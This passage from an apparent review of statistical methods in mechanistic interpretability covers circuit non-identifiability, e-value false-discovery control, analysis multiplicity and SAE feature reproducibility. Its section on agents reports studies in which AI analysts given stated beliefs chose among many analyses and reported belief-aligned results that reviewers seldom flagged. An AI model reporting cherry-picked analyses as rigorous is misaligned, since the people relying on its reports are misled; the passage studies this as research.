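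Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively, in work presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, both when they located a circuit and then interpreted it and when they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many circuits remained even after they required each to be both faithful and minimal. They also found explanations for random networks.

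These were toy networks, and large language models may be more constrained because they have to do many things at once. But they also have far more parts to combine, which could make the problem worse. Until someone can search a large model as thoroughly, a researcher who finds one circuit that works has little basis for claiming it is the only one.

### Activation scores and interventions

Most feature searches first rank features by how closely their activations follow a behavior. Researchers then ablate the top features or steer with them, which means pushing the activations along a feature's direction. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that how closely a feature follows a behavior does not in general determine the effect of ablating it or steering with it.

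Let x stand for the model's activations and F(x) for its output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Across the available prompts, the activations vary along only some directions. The proposition concerns the first-order effect of an intervention, which is the change it makes to the activations multiplied by the slope of F. If the average change includes any movement outside the directions of variation, the observations are compatible with every possible value of this effect. The proof requires that no other assumption has ruled out the alternative versions of F.

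The simplest case has two prompts, with activations x₁ and x₂. Take a direction v of length one at right angles to the line between them, and for any number t define

Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t × v·(x − x₁).

The added term is zero at both prompts, so every Fₜ gives the same outputs on them. But pushing the activations a distance ε along v adds ε × t to the effect, and t can be any number.

For example, suppose two prompts give activations of (1, 0) and (3, 0), and outputs of 2 and 4. The output might be the first number in each pair plus one, or it might be that plus five times the second number. Both rules fit the two prompts exactly, but raising the second number by one does nothing under the first rule and raises the output by five under the second. A rule with minus five in place of five would fit equally well, and the same change would then lower the output by five.

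The condition is easy to meet in small samples. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, and no group used for evaluation had more than 11 prompts. Eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions, whereas GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers for each word. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the observed directions. A large and varied dataset would leave fewer directions unexplored, but features that usually occur together would still be hard to tell apart. If two features are always active together and the model uses only one of them, their activations predict its output equally well.

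A researcher with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to every activation, with one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues ablated features one at a time in four models and checked how often the gradient and a probe each predicted the direction of the resulting change. The probe was a regression of the output on the feature's activation.

| Model | Gradient predicted the right sign | Probe predicted the right sign |
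|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's 17% to 35% is worse than a coin toss in large part because of the scoring. The probe read only the last position in the text. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, and the comparison counted that as wrong. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that averaged over positions. The signs these probes predicted differed from the gradient's for 34% to 54% of features in three of the models and for about 16% in Llama. This is a fairer measure of how much activation evidence can mislead, and in those three models the result is still close to a coin toss.

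This matters for choosing which features to ablate, but it doesn't undermine an ablation result, because ablation measures the effect directly. In a comparison designed after the main results were known, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features for each task using gradients and an equal number using correlations. On prompts held out from the selection, ablating the features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. A researcher who uses correlations to narrow 20,000 features to a shortlist may discard the important ones before testing them, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix that error.

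### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu sum up the critics' view as "validation is not identification". Validation shows what happened when the researcher intervened, but identification requires a reason to think that the proposed mechanism, and no other, explains the result. They borrow this standard from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect must explain which assumptions let them infer it from their data.

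They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the paper.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

"Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to state that the IOI circuit includes every route by which the model identifies the right name, that patching does not activate another route, and that the logit difference captures the behavior of interest. The backup heads are directly relevant to the first assumption. On the second, later work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can activate a route the model does not normally use.

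Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined in full, although six discussed assumptions in part. They also report finding none in their larger audit, but that is almost no evidence, because its coders read only titles and abstracts.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section could easily turn into boilerplate. Asking for a test or a possible counterexample is the part of the requirement most likely to prevent this. "We assume the circuit is complete" is easy to write, but a reader can check a statement like "we would give up this claim if removing these heads left more than half the behavior intact."

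### Why better questions still need valid tests

Supporters of error control can accept all of this and still deny that sampling error is minor. The apparent brain activity in the original dead salmon fMRI study was a statistical mistake, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would have removed it. Similarly, if a researcher tests 20,000 useless features and reports the one that scores highest by chance, the finding is noise even if the measurement suits the claim.

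Optional stopping can also affect the test against random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the test as valid for any number of random networks, but this holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Suppose the real network is no different from the random ones. With 20 random networks, it has to beat all of them to reach p < 0.05, which happens 4.8% of the time. If one of the 20 beats it, the researcher may run 20 more. If none of those beats it, the p-value becomes 2/41, or 0.049. This adds 1.2 percentage points to the false positive rate, for a total of 6.0%. Further attempts would raise the rate again, and a researcher who tests every layer of BERT also needs to correct for the number of layers.

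Identification concerns what unlimited data from an experiment could establish, and estimation concerns how much the data in hand have established. Doing one well does not make up for neglecting the other. For example, Asiaee's method certified a random subset of a network's units as faithful. The result was precise, but the test did not distinguish a good explanation from an arbitrary one.

Both tasks begin with a declared estimand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for a distribution of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. This list overlaps heavily with what Asiaee asks researchers to declare, so writing one completes most of the other.

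The network with two copies of its input shows why the declared mix of interventions matters. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the researcher tests the circuit containing only A. If no run forces B to 1, the circuit's fidelity is 100%. If a tenth of the runs do, the circuit is wrong on half of those, and its fidelity is 95%, which would still earn a certificate for 90%. If half the runs force B to 1, fidelity falls to 75% and the circuit fails. A confidence sequence would be valid in all three cases, but a reader can't interpret the certificate without knowing the declared mix.

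The two camps agree on more than the dispute suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends confidence sets, corrections for multiple tests and preregistration, and it exempts exploratory work, as Nanda does. It also cites the circuit tests of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing example of what it recommends. The two camps still disagree about which problem to tackle first, and the answer depends on the study. A large average effect over 3,000 varied prompts is unlikely to be a fluke, so the researcher should focus on what it means. Someone who has picked the best of 20,000 features on 200 prompts should first check whether the result is a fluke.

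Both camps might accept this claim about the repeated-name feature: "On prompts drawn at random from these templates, with the rest of the model intact, ablating this feature lowers the logit difference more often than ablating an equally active control." A bettor could test this claim as written. It leaves open whether the feature represents repeated names and whether another feature would take over if this one were missing.

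## Keeping accounts of a whole search: many features, many analyses, abandoned runs

Researchers usually reach a claim about one feature after searching through many. Before finding the repeated-name feature, they may try dozens of features that do nothing, switch between measures and give up on runs that look hopeless. To judge the whole search, a reader needs a way to count the candidates, the alternative analyses and the abandoned runs.

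Statisticians have good rules for counting candidate features and abandoned runs, and following them is less burdensome than one might expect. Choices of analysis are harder to account for, because two reasonable analyses of the same network can support contradictory claims no matter how much data each uses.

### Six findings among 89 candidates

Suppose a researcher has K candidate features and an e-value for each. The e-BH rule, from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to this case. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

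K / (αk),

and reports the k features with the largest e-values. Here α is the false discovery rate (FDR) they are willing to accept.

With ten candidates and α = 10%, the cutoffs are 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on. If the e-values are 140, 60, 31, 27 and six values below 10, the researcher reports four features, because the fourth e-value exceeds 25. The feature with an e-value of 31 is included even though it is below the third cutoff. With 89 candidates and α = 5%, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,780, while six findings need about 297 each, which was the cutoff for Khera's six features.

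The rule is easier to remember in terms of money. The researcher splits one unit of starting capital equally among K accounts, one for each feature. At α = 5%, a lone finding's account must reach 20 units. With six findings, each finding's account must reach only a sixth of that, about 3.3 units. A stricter researcher could report only the features whose accounts reach 20, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less.

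The proof is short:

1. Suppose the rule reports R features. Each false one adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false.
2. Every reported feature has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K.
3. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the useless features.
4. Each of those e-values averages at most one, and there are at most K of them, so the false share averages at most α.

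The argument holds however the e-values depend on each other, so it covers features tested on the same prompts. With p-values and no assumption about dependence, the researcher would have to divide α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is about 10.7 for 24,576 features. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a p-value is usually stronger evidence than an e-value from the same data. Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values mainly where the assumptions behind the p-values are in doubt.

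They also give a rule for shortlists. A researcher who narrows K candidates to a shortlist after seeing the e-values can run e-BH on the shortlist alone, but has to shrink α in the same proportion. If someone picked 89 features from a dictionary of 24,576 because they did well on the same prompts used to compute the e-values, six findings would each need an e-value of 81,920. If the researcher had chosen the 89 on separate prompts, 297 would be enough.

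### What a wider search costs

These cutoffs look forbidding, but wealth grows exponentially when a feature really matters. For the earlier bettor with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6, and a true win rate of 75%, the average number of prompts needed is roughly the logarithm of the cutoff divided by 0.125. At α = 5%, the costs are:

| Candidates | E-value for a lone finding | Prompts needed | E-value for each of ten findings | Prompts needed |
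|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | – | – |
| 89 | 1,780 | 60 | 178 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 | 2,000 | 61 |
| 24,576 | 491,520 | 105 | 49,152 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 135 | 2,000,000 | 116 |

A lone finding among 24,576 features takes 4.4 times as many prompts as a single planned test, and each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 18 prompts. The same ratio holds for weaker features. If the true win rate is 60% and the researcher bets 20% each time, the number of prompts needed rises from about 149 to about 650. An ordinary test with a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 features needed about 110 prompts to detect a feature with a 75% win rate, so a wide search takes a similar number of prompts under either approach.

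The number of prompts needed per feature grows logarithmically with the size of the dictionary, but the total number of comparisons also depends on how many features are tested. Testing 24,576 features on 105 prompts each takes about 2.6 million comparisons. Dropping each feature once its wealth falls below 0.1 cuts the total to about 740,000, because a useless feature reaches that point after about 30 prompts on average. A feature with a 75% win rate has less than a 3% chance of ever falling below 0.1.

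Researchers therefore have little reason to hide the size of a search. A researcher who discloses testing 1,000 features instead of one has to run 55 more prompts on the feature they want to report, which takes moments on GPT-2 small.

### Candidates that turn up one at a time

e-BH requires knowing K, but in practice one result suggests the next feature to try, so nobody knows at the start how many there will be. Statisticians call this online testing. The usual solution is to divide the starting capital into an endless series of shrinking shares, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, where the t-th share is 1/(t(t + 1)). These shares never add up to more than one.

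Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a rule called e-LOND. When the t-th hypothesis arrives, the researcher reports it if its e-value is at least

1 / (α × share × (1 + number of findings so far)).

With the shares above and α = 5%, the hundredth hypothesis needs an e-value of 202,000 if there have been no findings yet, but only 20,200 after nine findings.

Under e-LOND, each decision is final. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) lets researchers add an earlier hypothesis to the findings, but never remove one. Suppose the first two features have e-values of 25 and 70. Their cutoffs as lone findings are 40 and 120, so e-LOND reports neither. As a pair, their cutoffs halve to 20 and 60, so the newer rule reports both. The newer rule never reports fewer findings than e-LOND, and it limits the average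 of the highest share of false findings reached at any point in the search. A researcher can therefore stop at any time, for example at the hundredth finding.

When K is unknown, a lone finding at the thousandth position takes about 135 prompts with these shares, compared with 79 if the researcher had planned for exactly 1,000 candidates. Shares that shrink too fast require many more prompts. If each share were half the one before, a lone finding at the hundredth position would take about 580.

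These rules allow any dependence between hypotheses, but a researcher who picks a feature because it did well on certain prompts still needs new prompts to test it.

### A ledger for the search

A researcher can keep these accounts in an ordinary table. Before each run, they enter:

1. the claim, including the feature, the control, the type of ablation, the score and the source of the prompts
2. the share of starting capital assigned to it
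3. the betting rule
4. the file or random seed that fixes which prompts come next

Afterward, researchers add the wins and losses, the final e-value and the reason for stopping to the table. An abandoned run stays in the table with its last e-value, and its share of the capital can't be reassigned to other runs. Researchers may abandon a run for any reason that doesn't depend on results still to come. They can restart a run that crashed before producing any results.

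Here is a ledger for a small search. The researcher has allowed for ten entries with equal shares and an FDR of 10%, and has used five entries so far:

| Entry | Feature and score | Prompts | Wins | E-value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated name, logit difference | 30 | 22 | 27.5 | finished |
| 2 | Any first name, logit difference | 20 | 9 | 0.07 | abandoned |
| 3 | The verb "gave", logit difference | 40 | 30 | 146 | finished |
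| 4 | Repeated name, probability of "Mary" | 30 | 21 | 11.8 | finished |
| 5 | Place names, logit difference | 12 | 5 | 0.15 | abandoned |

Reporting one feature requires an e-value of at least 100, and reporting two requires at least 50 for each, so the researcher can report only the feature for "gave". They go back to the repeated-name feature, run ten new prompts and win seven. This multiplies its e-value by 2.3, to 63, so they can now report both features.

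Leaving out the abandoned runs and the empty rows would have changed the result. With only entries 1, 3 and 4 in the table, the cutoffs would have been 30, 15 and 10, and all three entries would have passed before the researcher ran any extra prompts. That list would also have counted the repeated-name feature twice. If the researcher had decided at the start to average the two scores for that feature, it would have needed only one entry.

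New data for an old claim go into its existing entry, as the ten extra prompts did, but a change to the claim, such as a different control or a new set of templates, needs a new entry. A researcher who thinks ten entries may not be enough can give each of the ten a twentieth of the capital and keep the remaining half for later entries, which doubles every cutoff.

### When more data costs a finding

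With a single hypothesis, a researcher never has to regret collecting more data, because the 5% guarantee covers the highest wealth ever reached. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) show in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* that this is not true when testing several hypotheses with e-BH. Suppose there are two features and α is 5%. The researcher can report one feature if its e-value is at least 40, or both if each is at least 20. Feature A is at 30 and feature B at 12. The researcher runs more prompts on both, and A falls to 14 while B rises to 30, so they can still report neither. If they had run more prompts only on B, both features would be at 30 and they could report both.

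Using the highest e-value each feature ever reached can break the FDR guarantee. In an example that Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed to show this, the FDR was about 1.08 times its target. This small excess did not appear in their more ordinary simulation of 200 related hypotheses. They also describe formulas that make the highest value safe to use by shrinking it. One takes the square root and subtracts one, so a peak of 441 counts as 20. Of their two example formulas, the one that needs fewer prompts raises the number required for a lone finding among 24,576 features from about 105 to about 152.

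A simpler precaution is to stop testing a feature once its e-value reaches the cutoff for a single finding. The feature then stays on the list whatever happens to the others. The researcher can stop testing different features at different points, as long as the decision to stop testing a feature never uses information about that feature's future results.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, explain how easily such information can leak from one feature to another. Suppose features A and B always win and lose on the same prompts. A researcher who runs B on every prompt first then knows the outcome of each of A's bets in advance. Starting with one unit, they stop if the next prompt is a loss and still have one unit. If it is a win, they bet and have 1.4. The average is 1.2, although the bet was fair. Testing every feature on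 each prompt before moving to the next, the precaution described earlier, prevents this if the prompts are independent.

A reader may also want to know how many findings in one particular list are real, which the FDR does not measure. *Anytime-valid simultaneous lower confidence bounds for the true discovery proportion* (Preusse, 2025) puts a lower bound on this number by averaging e-values. The average over all the useless features has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. We do not know which features are useless, but if a group's average reaches 20, we can rule out that group as the full set of useless features.

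Suppose ten candidate features have e-values of 400, 300, 250, 90, 8 and five zeros. Every group that contains any of the top three averages more than 36, which is above the 20 needed for 95% confidence. The feature with 90 might not matter, because together with the 8 and the zeros it averages only 14. We can therefore be 95% confident that the top three features matter, and so that at least three of the top four do. The researcher may choose which features to ask about after seeing the results, and may repeat the calculation after every prompt.

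### When the analysis changes the claim

A ledger works well for candidates because each one gets its own test. But an analytic choice, such as which metric to use, affects the claim itself, and a researcher may make it once, out of habit, without thinking of it as a choice.

Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, the preregistered circuit study from August 2026, measured how much such choices matter. Mahale used one software library to find circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and varied these settings:

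- seven objectives for ranking connections
- seven types of ablation, five of which also need one of four kinds of corrupted prompt
- four metrics for judging the circuit
- three thresholds for deciding how large the circuit should be
- two versions of the prompts
- five random seeds, which determine the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the other 8,279 produced none that met the threshold.

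A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behavior arises (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale chose this kind of claim because the EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. If two competent analysts would file contradictory documents about the same system, a regulator cannot rely on either.

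Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations that produced a circuit. The next most common, from 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale also calculated how often claims differed between combinations that shared a setting:

| What the two combinations share | Pairs with different claims |
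|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The 73.2% figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 of the network's 32,491 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many pairs were bound to receive different size labels. The 27.1% figure better measures disagreement about where the behavior arises, but it includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same claim because they cover so much of the network. We calculate from Mahale's published figures that circuits of equal size with at most 2,000 connections led to different claims about 45% of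 the time.

The circuits are still better than random ones. Pairs of real circuits gave different claims 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits that Mahale matched for size. Mahale found little sign that circuits with different connections do the same job. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, and the prompts that one circuit got right were almost unrelated to those that the other got right.

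The study covers one model and one task, so we do not know whether other circuits are as unstable. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The grid also gives every option equal weight, whereas researchers use some far more than others. The threshold rule rejected 78% of the combinations that used one metric and almost none of those that used another, so just over half of the surviving circuits come from the second metric.

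Only the seed row concerns random variation in which prompts the researcher drew, which is the uncertainty that p-values and e-values describe. Sharing a seed barely changed how often the claims differed. This comparison understates the seed's effect because everything else was still varying, but the metric made a large difference under the same conditions.

A researcher could record all 15,840 combinations and raise the cutoff accordingly. That would guard against a chance result in one of them, but it would not show whether the behavior arises in early or late layers. With enough prompts, both claims could pass the higher cutoff, because each correctly describes what its own analysis finds. Mahale suggests reporting the share of reasonable analyses that support the most common claim, and relying on the claim only if that share is at least 80%, or 90% or 95% for a stricter standard. The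 share for the IOI circuit is 41%, which is below all three thresholds.

For a simpler claim about one feature, the researcher could make the choice of analysis part of the bet by picking the type of ablation and the metric at random from a declared list on each prompt. A large e-value would then support a claim about the average over the whole list, and no single choice could produce that e-value alone.

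### Circuits that change with the prompts

The choice of prompts matters more when the claim is about exact connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) kept the settings fixed and varied the data for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit.

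They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. A circuit can replace a quarter of its connections and still be mostly in the late layers, which may be why changing the seed had so little effect on Mahale's broader claims.

Part of the instability comes from the network. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. This variation is manageable, since using 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the average. But circuit searches usually rely on a fast approximation of these effects, and its standard deviation often exceeded its average. The search then keeps connections that score above a cutoff,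 so a small change in a score can add or remove one.

The problem may be smaller than the figure of 0.56 suggests. Circuits from entirely new datasets, made with the same prompt generator, had an average overlap of 0.79, and those from paraphrased prompts had 0.80. Many of the circuits were tiny, with 3 to 12 connections for the IOI task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so replacing one or two connections changes the overlap a lot.

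Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. For one task in that Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search. One version's circuit overlapped by only 0.09 with the most typical circuit, yet six of the seven circuits matched the model's answers about equally well. They recommend rerunning the search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. This check would catch a circuit that depends on a lucky set of prompts, but it would miss a dependence on the settings because it changes only the data.

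### Agents that try a hundred analyses

AI agents can now write and run an analysis, look at the result and try another analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents real data and four disputed questions from politics, health, psychology and biology, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

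Each agent also received a short statement of belief, for example in favor of immigration or against it, and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results. On the immigration question, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. This gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents saw more results, and grew again when they chose what to report.

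Readers of the final reports would have struggled to notice this. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Miao and colleagues also showed 40 of the reports to experts with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields. For 78% of those 40, most of the experts who read the report found no major error.

In another test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with people's attitudes. The gap between the two groups of agents shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. The remaining gap came from agents choosing convenient results from noise, which is the kind of error a count of analyses can correct. The larger gap in the real data probably also reflects real differences between analyses. For example, models tended to give negative results when they used the number of immigrants living in a country and positive results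 when they used the number arriving.

Agents also disagreed in other experiments. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets on the same trading data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) told agents which quantity to estimate but left them to clean the data and choose the statistical model. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that these agents' conclusions still varied about as much as those of human analysts.

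None of these studies is about interpretability, but an agent looking for circuits has similar freedom. It can switch the metric, the ablation or the control after every result, and an experiment on a small model may cost even less than $1.68.

Agents also make the analyses in a search easier to count, because the software that runs the agents can log every one. Suppose an agent tests one feature in 100 ways and reports the best result. A reader with the log knows that the e-value has to reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes about 61 prompts instead of 24 for a feature with a 75% win rate. Without the log, the reader might accept an e-value of 20, even though the agent had up to a 100% chance of finding one that high by luck.

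Miao and colleagues instead use the logs to estimate a result's m-value, which is the chance that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Of the human teams' results, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of this collection.

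A result with an extreme m-value can still be right, because the best analysis may be one that few people or agents think of. The m-value also depends on which agents did the sampling and what beliefs they received. In interpretability, it would serve much the same purpose as Mahale's share of agreeing analyses, except that agents would generate the options instead of taking them from a fixed grid.

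Someone still has to work out which choices a log contains. The tool *ForkSCOPE* reads the code and written report of each analysis, lists the decisions it finds, and links each one to the relevant lines of code. It also flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the report. Finding decisions in the analyses themselves is useful because a list drawn up in advance tends to be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' work in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not fit the categories prepared for them.

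A complete log of one run may leave out other runs in the same search. For about $34, a researcher could run twenty agents and submit only the log with the best result, much as they could run an experiment privately before preregistering it. Miao and colleagues, who spent about $100 on their collection of analyses for the immigration question, suggest that reviewers run their own agents on the same data to see how unusual the reported result is.

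## Do reported features hold up when tested again?

Defenders of informal practice say that anyone who doubts a result can rerun it in minutes. Their case depends partly on how often findings hold up when rerun. Nobody has measured this across the field, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 retested features and circuits.

The kind of failure a retest can detect depends on what the researcher changes. Testing on new prompts can expose a result that came from a lucky sample. Training a new SAE shows whether a feature is peculiar to one dictionary. Ablating a feature can reveal that it accompanies a behavior without causing it, and testing a different model shows whether the claim extends beyond the original one.

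### A feature for cryptographic keys

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that were more active on the IOI prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 first names, and short lists of places and objects, and recorded the activations of all 24,576 features of a public SAE. The model got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. They compared each feature's average activation in the two groups and applied the Holm correction, which, like the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less.

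After the correction, 146 features passed. The strongest had an average activation of 10.3 on the failed prompts and 0.2 on the others, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations (by convention, 0.8 is large). Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE features, labels this feature "cryptographic keys". The prompts included eight objects that one person gives to another, including "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. This pattern suggests but does not establish that the word "keys" activates a concept from computing, which then disrupts the search for the right name.

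Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this account by ablating the feature on the 45 prompts. The number of correct answers fell from three to two, but it should have risen to about 40 if the feature were the whole cause. They also repeated the search on four new sets of 300 prompts. The model still failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but a different feature ranked first each time. When they removed the keys prompts from the original set, only five features passed, partly because only 19 failures were left.

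The change in the top-ranked feature is less serious than it sounds, because the features that came first in the new sets had ranked second, third and fifth in the original one. Their effects there were between 2.78 and 2.90, close to that of the top feature. These features probably all respond to "keys", since no effect larger than about 1.4 remained without the "keys" prompts. This also limits what can be concluded from the ablation, because removing one such feature leaves the others in place. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they have ruled out only the simplest causal explanation.

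The scoring is another reason for caution. It counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, even in a natural continuation such as "the keys to the house", so GPT-2 small may not have mixed up the names at all.

Chance does not plausibly explain the association, whose p-value is below one in ten billion even after the correction. But the test treated 300 prompts as independent when they contained only eight objects. A feature that responds to one object and has nothing to do with failure still has a one-in-eight chance of responding to the object associated with failure. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, several are likely to respond to "keys", and all of them could pass the test even with a correction for early stopping.

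### Matches that never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested features in a tiny network whose true features were known. The network compressed 32 features into eight numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on it and matched each known feature to the most similar SAE direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 as a successful match. Bal then switched on one known feature at a time, on 500 inputs, and checked whether its match ever became active. Ablating a match that never becomes active has no effect, because it is already at zero.

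In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a successful match, but two of the matches never activated for their features, despite similarities above 0.999. In both cases, the network stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE used a single feature for the pair. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, this feature activated for only one of the two.

Bal's abstract makes a more alarming claim about a deliberately poor SAE, that up to 77% of its successful matches never activated. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and most of those 17 fell below the 0.9 standard for success. When Bal retrained the SAE with stricter control over the arithmetic, 18 matches met the standard, and three of those (17%) never activated.

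Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. With the standard lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matches (14%) never activated. With so few matches, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to 58%. For each concept, Bal used only eight prompts in which it was present. A feature that responds to a fifth of such prompts would activate on none of the eight 17% of the time.

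Cho and colleagues got more positive results in their single-token study, where deleting such features lowered the corresponding word's score in 178 of 208 layer tests. They selected the features from the SAE's weights and the model's word embeddings, without running any text, so a lucky sample of text cannot have influenced the choice. They also compared the features with random ones that were about as active. Of the 30 tests that failed, 24 came from Gemma-3-1B, where the effects tended to be smaller.

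A layer can pass even if many of its features do very little, because each test measures the features as a group. Across 26,594 features, ablation changed the word's score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of noun features, so a noun feature picked at random would usually have a very small effect.

### Training the dictionary again

A reported feature is usually one direction in one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked whether the same directions appear in a second SAE. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values.

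An SAE has two sets of directions, one for detecting features and one for rebuilding the activations. For each set, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both sets, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). The SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

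They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had explanations that scored well, so a sensible label does not show that a feature will reappear. SAEs of an older design had more features in common, and some earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries had found an overlap above 90%.

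Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, layer and dictionary size were different, and because they compared only the directions the SAEs use to reconstruct activations.

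Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features and of unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. The unstable groups were four times as large to make up for their features' lower activity, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic explanations of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often described phrases or grammatical roles.

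Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same information, as two maps can show the same town with grids drawn at different angles. The features' directions changed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. But that region spans roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur even if the directions were random.

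Whether features reappear also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference, but for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize, if they ever do.

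If an ablation shows that subtracting a direction lowers the logit difference in GPT-2 small, that result still holds when someone trains another SAE. But retraining casts doubt on the further claim that the direction is one of the natural units of the model's computation. Researchers can check that claim by training a few more SAEs and looking for the feature in each.

### Planning a rhyme

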